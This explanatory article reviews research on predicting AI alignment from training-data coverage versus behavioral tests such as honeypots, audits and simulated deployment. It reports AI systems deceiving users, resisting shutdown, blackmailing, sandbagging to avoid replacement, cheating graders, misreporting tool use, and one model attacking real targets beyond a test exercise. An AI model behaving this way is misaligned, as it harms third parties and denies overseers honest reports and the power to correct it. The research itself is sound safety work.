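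Ye and colleagues found that methods based on subliminal learning worked better for simple preferences, such as favoring academic careers, than for open-ended behavior. They also used LoRA, so their results do not show whether the effect requires LoRA.

### Business skills and dishonesty

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, its released predecessor, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

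The misbehavior had appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs, which created the simulation, found no clear instances of the misbehavior in Opus 4.8. But the new model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At maximum effort, it finished with $2,992, while Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937. The gap was smaller at high effort, a lower setting, where Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971.

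The evidence that this training caused the dishonesty is weaker than the evidence from the insecure code experiments. Anthropic did not publish a comparison between two models that differed only in this training, or say how much dishonesty the training added. The two releases also differ in other ways. Still, Anthropic monitors how particular training environments affect alignment, and it accepted a large drop in business performance to remove this one, which suggests it found the connection convincing.

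On a coverage map with dimensions for role and temptation, business training would probably fill cells for an AI manager with a profit motive. This would raise the coverage score whether the training rewarded honest dealing or only the final balance.

### Predicting side effects by reading the data

If experts could spot these problems in advance, a developer could combine a coverage score with a careful review of the data. Ye and colleagues tested whether experts can, using 64 datasets of about 150 short exchanges each between a user and an assistant. They asked machine-learning researchers to read a dataset and pick which of eight behaviors a small model would show after training on it. The options included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and acting like someone from the nineteenth century.

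Participants saw ten exchanges at first and could open the rest. They typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset. To check their attention, the researchers included one extra dataset that openly displayed a behavior and excluded four people who missed it. The other 21 made 168 predictions.

In one dataset from the same collection, users ask about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and how to explain addition to a child, and the assistant gives ordinary answers. A model trained on this dataset told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home." Of the model's 80 test responses, 27 showed at least a weak sign of encouraging drunk driving.

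Ye and colleagues originally planned to count a prediction as correct only if it named the behavior for which they had chosen the dataset. They then found that many datasets induced several of the eight behaviors, so they also accepted predictions that named any of the eight that the dataset induced.

| Predictor | Any induced behavior | Intended behavior only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
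| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |

The last row follows from the finding that 43 of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, but the study does not report it. Someone who answered "resisting shutdown" every time, without reading anything, would have done slightly better than the researchers under the looser rule. GPT-5.6 Sol also chose resisting shutdown in 64 of the 82 trials where it missed the intended behavior, and it got credit for 44 of those 64.

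The stricter rule therefore gives a better comparison, and the model still did far better than the researchers. The researchers beat guessing by 13 points under one rule and 8 under the other, with 95% intervals about 14 points wide. They probably detected some signal, but not much. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they were aware of the difficulty.

Datasets that resembled real training data were the hardest to judge. Participants scored 22 points above chance on the least natural-looking third of the datasets, but only 7 points above chance on the most natural-looking third.

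A developer would face a harder task, because they would not have a list of eight possible side effects. When Ye and colleagues removed the list and let Claude Opus 4.8 make four guesses about each dataset in the full collection, its best guess fully matched the intended behavior 19% of the time and did not match at all another 19%. The rest were partial or weak matches.

### How common are these effects?

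Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets from a collection of 6,575 that they had built to have surprising side effects. The 64 range from fairly predictable to very surprising. The 63% and 86% figures therefore measure how well people and a model judged datasets from this collection, not how often ordinary data produces surprises. The size of the collection shows that many such datasets can exist, but not that developers often create them by accident.

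Many of the effects were also small. After training on one dataset about houseplants, stripped screws and puppies, the model showed signs of acting like someone from the past in only 6 of 81 test responses. When the researchers retrained on each of 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, only 66% met the standard for inclusion again. They note that Betley and colleagues' bird-name study had similar trouble with repeatability.

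On the other hand, 72% of the datasets in the original collection changed behavior in all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, including one about eight times larger. The figure was 53% among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict. But a dataset passed this test if it raised the behavior significantly above the model's starting rate, and ordinary data can sometimes do that too. Fine-tuning on 150 random examples from Tulu 3, a standard training collection, was enough to pass a similar test for some behaviors.

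So ordinary data does have side effects, but some apparent surprises may come from fine-tuning in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared a model trained on four kinds of bad data, including insecure code and bad medical advice, with one trained on an equally varied mixture of four harmless kinds. On one measure of how far training had shifted the model, the bad mixture scored 128 and the harmless one 115. About 90% of the shift would therefore have occurred without any bad data, and a study without the harmless mixture would have greatly overstated the effect of the bad data.

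### Does dilution help?

Real training sets mix many sources, so harmful examples usually make up only a small share. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. The dilution seemed to work on the standard questions, where GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time when insecure code made up 90% of its training data and 22.3% of the time when it made up 20%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 43.3% and 31.2%. Some misalignment remained even at 5% insecure code. A developer who added the chats to improve coverage would have raised the coverage score and improved the standard test results,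 but the model would still have given misaligned answers in programming contexts.

The same thing happened when the harmful and harmless examples were much more alike. In a set of recipes, every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

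Other studies found that dilution had limited benefits. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one Qwen model learned from medical data to misbehave when a trigger was present. It did so 22.8% of the time with no harmless data and 19.2% when half the data was harmless. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chats to harmful financial, medical or sports data reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but did not eliminate it, even without a trigger. Bad advice looks more like ordinary conversation than insecure code does, so ordinary questions may be close enough to the training data to bring out the behavior.

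Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean, contrasting examples can strengthen a hidden effect. Developers also can't rely on removing the bad examples first, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

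Training on good data afterward looks more promising than mixing it in. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41% even with the Python prompt. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, but far below the 22.3% from the mixture. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) tested diluting the trained weights instead of the data, by blending in weights from harmless training. In all four models, the broad misalignment faded sooner than the narrow bad behavior that had caused it.

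Developers can also try inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the behavior in the bad examples seem less like a sign of bad character. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler data. When they tested without the instruction, the share of responses identifying as Hitler fell from 31% to 1% or less in seven of the ten models trained this way. When they put the instruction back, the share was close to 100%.

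In all of these experiments, harmful data made up a much larger share of the training set than a few stray examples would in a set of millions. The experiments show that dilution can hide a problem from standard tests, but they do not measure how often this happens in large, mixed datasets, where it may well be rare.

### Better forecasts

Side effects that people miss may still be predictable. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the prediction task as estimating the chance of an unintended behavior before training, using the dataset and the model. It reports that neither people nor leading models could effectively recognize the warning signs in the data. GPT-5.6 Sol's later success suggests that newer models are better at this, although the datasets were different and the model chose from only eight options.

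However, more capable models are not always better forecasters. The most expensive of three GPT-5.6 models was less accurate than a cheaper one on several types of dataset in Ye and colleagues' collection. The purpose-built system in *Alignment Forecasting* used past failure rates as well as the data itself.

Forecasts can become much more accurate after some training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed an unwanted persona in the subject they were trained on with how often they showed it in other subjects. The researchers fitted this relationship on some models and used it to predict the behavior of others. It typically explained 94% of the variation for a sycophantic persona and 67% for an unsafe one. The relationship also depended on which layers the researchers trained. The unsafe persona generally spread more when they updated only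 early layers than only deep ones, and no measure of the dataset could capture that difference.

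## Does testing the trained model predict better than measuring its data?

A developer can train the model and test how it behaves instead of measuring its data. The strongest evidence that such tests can predict behavior after release comes from OpenAI, which replayed real conversations with unreleased models. OpenAI usually predicted correctly which kinds of misbehavior would become much more or less common after release. When it used prompts chosen for their difficulty instead, its predictions were about as accurate as coin flips. So a behavioral test can predict well, but its accuracy depends heavily on where its situations come from. No published study seems to have compared a coverage score and a behavioral test as predictors of the same later behavior.

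### Four kinds of test

Honeypot evaluations show what a model does when misbehavior would help it reach a goal. A program can check the outcomes of some of these evaluations. OpenAI uses coding problems that are impossible to solve as stated, so any model that passes the automatic checks must have cheated. It also uses scenarios from the testing organization Apollo to test for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose.

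In an automated audit, one model tests another. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, generates multi-turn conversations to test for behaviors such as deception, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, the auditing model can follow up on a suspicious answer.

Specification-compliance tests check a model against its alignment target. In OpenAI's version, each prompt targets one clause of the Model Spec that limits what a model may do, and a grader decides whether the response complies. A developer could compute a coverage score for the test itself by counting the clauses that have at least one prompt.

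Developers also test a new model on real conversations by removing the assistant's last response and having the new model write a replacement. One such test from OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations that reliably lead models to deceive the user. In another method, deployment simulation, OpenAI draws recent conversations at random, so the share of bad responses is an estimate of how often users will see them.

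All of these tests require a model, though it can still be in training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic audited during training, and several problems surfaced, including the blackmail behavior. Testing throughout training can also show which stage changed a behavior. In OpenAI's experiment with documents about good and bad AIs, results on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning. Replaying conversations also requires an earlier model that people already use for similar purposes.

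### What a data score would miss

Behavioral tests respond to anything that changes a model's behavior, even if the developer didn't think to measure it. For example, honeypot tests showed how much the final rewriting of responses mattered in Anthropic's advice data. Tests can also catch side effects of seemingly harmless data, such as outdated bird names, before anyone has worked out the cause.

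Testing the trained model can also show how well good behavior withstands later training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had already been through reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, and the other had been through no reinforcement learning. Both got worse at medicine. Outside medicine, scores on a general misalignment test, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.36 for the model without reinforcement learning and by only 0.08 for the trait-trained model. Scores for following the Model Spec fell by 0.27 and 0.16, respectively. The comparison included no model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which might have given the same protection. Even so, counting cells in the medical data could not have revealed the difference between these two models.

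### What does a perfect score mean?

Suppose a model goes through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model shows no failures in 300 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.99%. That may not be very reassuring, because a rate just under 1% would produce almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out rarer failures takes far more trials. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations per model, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

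The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and honeypot trials often aren't. Suppose the 300 trials are 100 variants of each of three scenarios, and the model treats all variants of a scenario alike. The developer then has only three independent observations, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 63%.

The limit also applies only to situations like those in the sample. If all 300 trials are chats, and a tenth of real use involves tools, the model could fail every time it has tools. Its overall failure rate would then be at least 10% despite the perfect score. Spreading the trials over the 18-cell map of temptations, roles and tools would help, but each cell would get only about 17 trials. The developer could then conclude only that the failure rate in any one cell is below about 16%.

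A test suite therefore has a coverage problem too. Training on data that resembles the tests makes this worse because it can improve the test score without improving results on a broader audit, as with Anthropic's artificial honeypots.

Even after extensive testing, a model can behave much worse than its results suggested, as Claude Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic released the model, it reported that its automated audit had found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later gave the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model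 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

The audit may still have been right about the situations it sampled, because a model can misbehave rarely on average and yet behave badly in a fifth of runs of one unusual kind. But in its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

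### Do models behave differently when they recognize a test?

Evaluation awareness, or recognizing that a situation is a test, became a practical problem for honeypots in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), discusses three scenarios that give a model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Both models often wrote that they seemed to be in a test. Anthropic did not report full results for Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

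Anthropic had also trained both models on similar scenarios, so their good scores could reflect good values, familiarity with the scenarios, recognition of the test, or some mixture of these.

Newer models show more awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity during its audits. A judge then rated how strongly the model treated each situation as a test, from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness appeared connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A model might have made the same choice anyway, so the figure doesn't mean that 43% of its good behavior was for show. The essay criticizes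 Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction.

One way to estimate this is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot's prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

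peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, although it seemed much more honest on the rest of the researcher's benchmark, where it cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the work took only a few days and the added line was tried in only one environment.

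The problem also occurs outside Anthropic's models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, which mentioned being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. It named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed so that it would remain in use.

Awareness can also make behavior worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often argued, invalidly, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a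 simulation. This is sensible, since a model that mistakes a real situation for a test could do serious damage.

Developers can try to make tests more realistic. Researchers at Anthropic gave Petri's auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its transcripts then passed for real use 32.8% of the time in a comparison test, up from 4.6%. The rate at which the tested models exploited loopholes did not change significantly. Perhaps recognizing an audit had little effect on that behavior, or perhaps the audits were still too easy to recognize.

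Replaying real conversations works much better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least about 99% of transcripts from every conventional test. Many clues were simple matters of format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

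A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating its alignment in 27% of the scheming tests, 1.2% of the reward-hacking tests and 0.02% of real conversations.

### Which test should coverage predict?

Researchers need a measure of good behavior to test whether coverage predicts it, and existing evaluations agree too weakly for any one of them to be enough. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between pairs of evaluations. That agreement is weak but real, since randomly shuffling the scores nearly always gave an average between −0.019 and 0.029.

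A single shared factor explained 28.2% of the variance in the scores, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. For each evaluation, the researchers used the shared factor from all the others to predict how models would rank. The average correlation was 0.288, and it fell to 0.165 after they controlled for the models' general capability.

Tests with similar purposes don't always agree either. Two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, were not strongly correlated. The researchers' own test of beneficial traits had an average correlation of 0.25 with the others. It correlated strongly with a factuality test (0.85) and a deception test (0.84), so its correlation with many of the rest must have been much lower.

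Each of these correlations is imprecise because it comes from only 13 models. All 13 are from one developer, and correlations tend to be lower when the models compared are similar.

Averaging many tests helps considerably. If the average correlation between two tests is $\bar r$, a standard formula from psychological testing estimates how closely an average of $k$ tests would correlate with an average of $k$ other tests of the same kind:

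$$R = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.107$, this gives 0.55 for 10 tests and 0.80 for 33.

This may partly explain a result that seems to contradict the weak correlations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers respond to 10,000 public chats, and asked a judge model to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that had published Petri results, the two methods gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.973. Both methods combine many behaviors into one score, and the models differed more from one another than those in OpenAI's study did.

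Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret the agreement. Behavior in everyday chats may reflect a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behavior, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as making things up or refusing at the wrong times. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence about blackmail or resistance to oversight. They also had to use release dates to infer some of the model names on the Petri chart.

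The choice of test could easily decide whether a study finds that coverage matters. Suppose coverage has a true correlation of 0.5 with the general tendency behind all the tests. If the tests correlate with each other as weakly as OpenAI's do, coverage's expected correlation with a typical single test is $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.107} = 0.16$. Researchers would need about 290 datasets for an 80% chance of detecting it. With the average of 33 tests, the expected correlation would rise to about 0.45 and the number of datasets needed would fall to about 37. These numbers are rough, because models trained on different datasets may not vary in the same ways as OpenAI's released models.

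A single test could also give the wrong answer. In OpenAI's experiment with documents, different models scored best on the two chat tests that clearly separated the document-trained models. In the agentic tests, the model trained on good documents was the best of the three at avoiding collusion and falsified logs, but the worst at verifying long documents. Researchers who ran only one of these tests could have reported that the documents worked, failed or backfired, depending on the test.

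A study of coverage should therefore name several tests in advance and report both the average and the separate results, because an average could hide a serious failure. For example, a model's average may rise even if it starts sabotaging its overseers on one test, as long as it improves slightly on 30 tests of everyday honesty.

### Do tests predict conduct after release?

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the best evidence on this question. Williams and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut each sampled conversation off after a user's message and had the next model write the response. A grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tool use. After the new model was released, the same grader checked real conversations with it. The researchers fixed their predictions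 for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but made those for earlier models retrospectively.

OpenAI's usual tests consist of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They cover only forbidden content, and 13 of the misbehavior rates they track changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the usual tests. Across all kinds of misbehavior, including deception, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

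The usual tests measured models' actual behavior and still predicted poorly, so a test doesn't necessarily beat a data score just because it measures behavior. Difficult prompts are useful for finding out whether a model can fail, but they seem much less useful for predicting how often it will.

Simulation was also fairly good at predicting the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so a forecast that nothing would change could also correlate highly with the actual rates.

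Williams and colleagues tested that simpler forecast for GPT-5.4 by assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but was not better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where prediction matters most.

The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that with perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

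Calculator hacking also shows the main advantage of using real conversations. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody had a category for it, and a coverage map drawn up in advance would probably not have included it. The researchers later found it by running an automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem before release.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happened once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million would have about a 10% chance of including it. The main study also left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The same grader produced both the predicted and the actual rates, so any deception it cannot detect would be missing from both, and the prediction would still look accurate.

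Outside auditors can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, whose public chats date from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions of which of two models would behave better were right 64% of the time.

The WildChat results also show why coverage matters for tests. The old chats contain very little tool use. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work was complete, Sheahan and Carroll found prediction errors about 37 times larger than for the others. Coverage of the test situations therefore helped indicate where the predictions would fail, but this doesn't show that coverage of the training data predicts values.

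Simulating agents is harder because their tools change things, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside the company. When that model had access to the original records, the code and past tool responses, the simulations were almost impossible to tell from real work. A judge picked the simulated version as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This method could eventually cover situations that chats miss, but so far its predictions have been checked much less against how models behave after release.

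### Using coverage and tests together

The available figures for each method measure success at different tasks, so they cannot be ranked against one another.

| | Coverage scores | Activation-based predictors | Behavioral tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest use | When the data exists | Before training on the data, with a model to run | When a partly trained model exists |
| Main cost | Labeling the examples | Running a model on contrasting answers | Training a model, then running and grading many trials |
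| What they detect | Empty or sparse cells | Values likely to rise or fall together | Bad behavior, whatever its cause |
| What they miss | Response quality, hidden patterns and missing dimensions | Rare examples and much of the effect of the training method | Untested situations and behavior that changes under testing |
| Known predictive strength | Not measured for values | Correlation of 0.45 with transfer between values (Liu and colleagues) and 0.74 with value changes in one model (Sun and colleagues) | Correct direction for 12 of 13 large changes with replayed chats and 7 of 13 with difficult prompts (Williams and colleagues) |

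Measuring coverage takes little effort, so it can be done first to guide what to test. For example, the developer with 9,000 chat examples has an 18-cell map where the nine cells without tools are full and the nine with tools are empty. The developer trains a model and runs 50 varied honeypots in each cell, 900 in total.

Suppose eight of the nine full cells have no failures, but the model fails 6 of 50 trials in the cell for an AI manager facing a threat of shutdown without tools. That cell already has 1,000 training examples, so adding more of the same is unlikely to help. The developer reads some of the existing examples and finds that the assistant always accepts the shutdown but never gives a reason, so the responses need rewriting. The developer would have missed this problem by testing only the empty cells.

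Six of the nine empty cells also had no failures in 300 trials, which puts their combined failure rate below about 1% for scenarios like these. The developer can reasonably leave those six empty for now. In the other three, where an AI manager has tools, the model failed 30 of 150 trials.

Coverage correctly flags those three cells, but it equally flags the six where nothing went wrong. To find out what makes the three different, the developer reads the failures and notices that in 27 of the 30, the AI could act without a person's approval. The map has no dimension for approval. The developer writes 150 new scenarios in two versions that differ only in whether a person must approve each action. The model fails 2 times with approval and 31 times without it.

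The developer now splits each cell that involves tools in two, based on whether the AI needs approval. The map grows from 18 cells to 27, so coverage falls from 50% to 33% even though the data hasn't changed. The developer uses the new cells to decide where to add training examples, and writes them without looking at the failed scenarios, which remain held out.

After retraining, the developer reruns the held-out honeypot scenarios, an automated audit, and a set of replayed conversations in which agents worked without approval. If failures drop in all three, the model has probably learned something that generalizes. If they drop only in the honeypots, the new examples may have taught the model to recognize them, and filling the remaining cells in the same way would raise the coverage score without fixing the problem.
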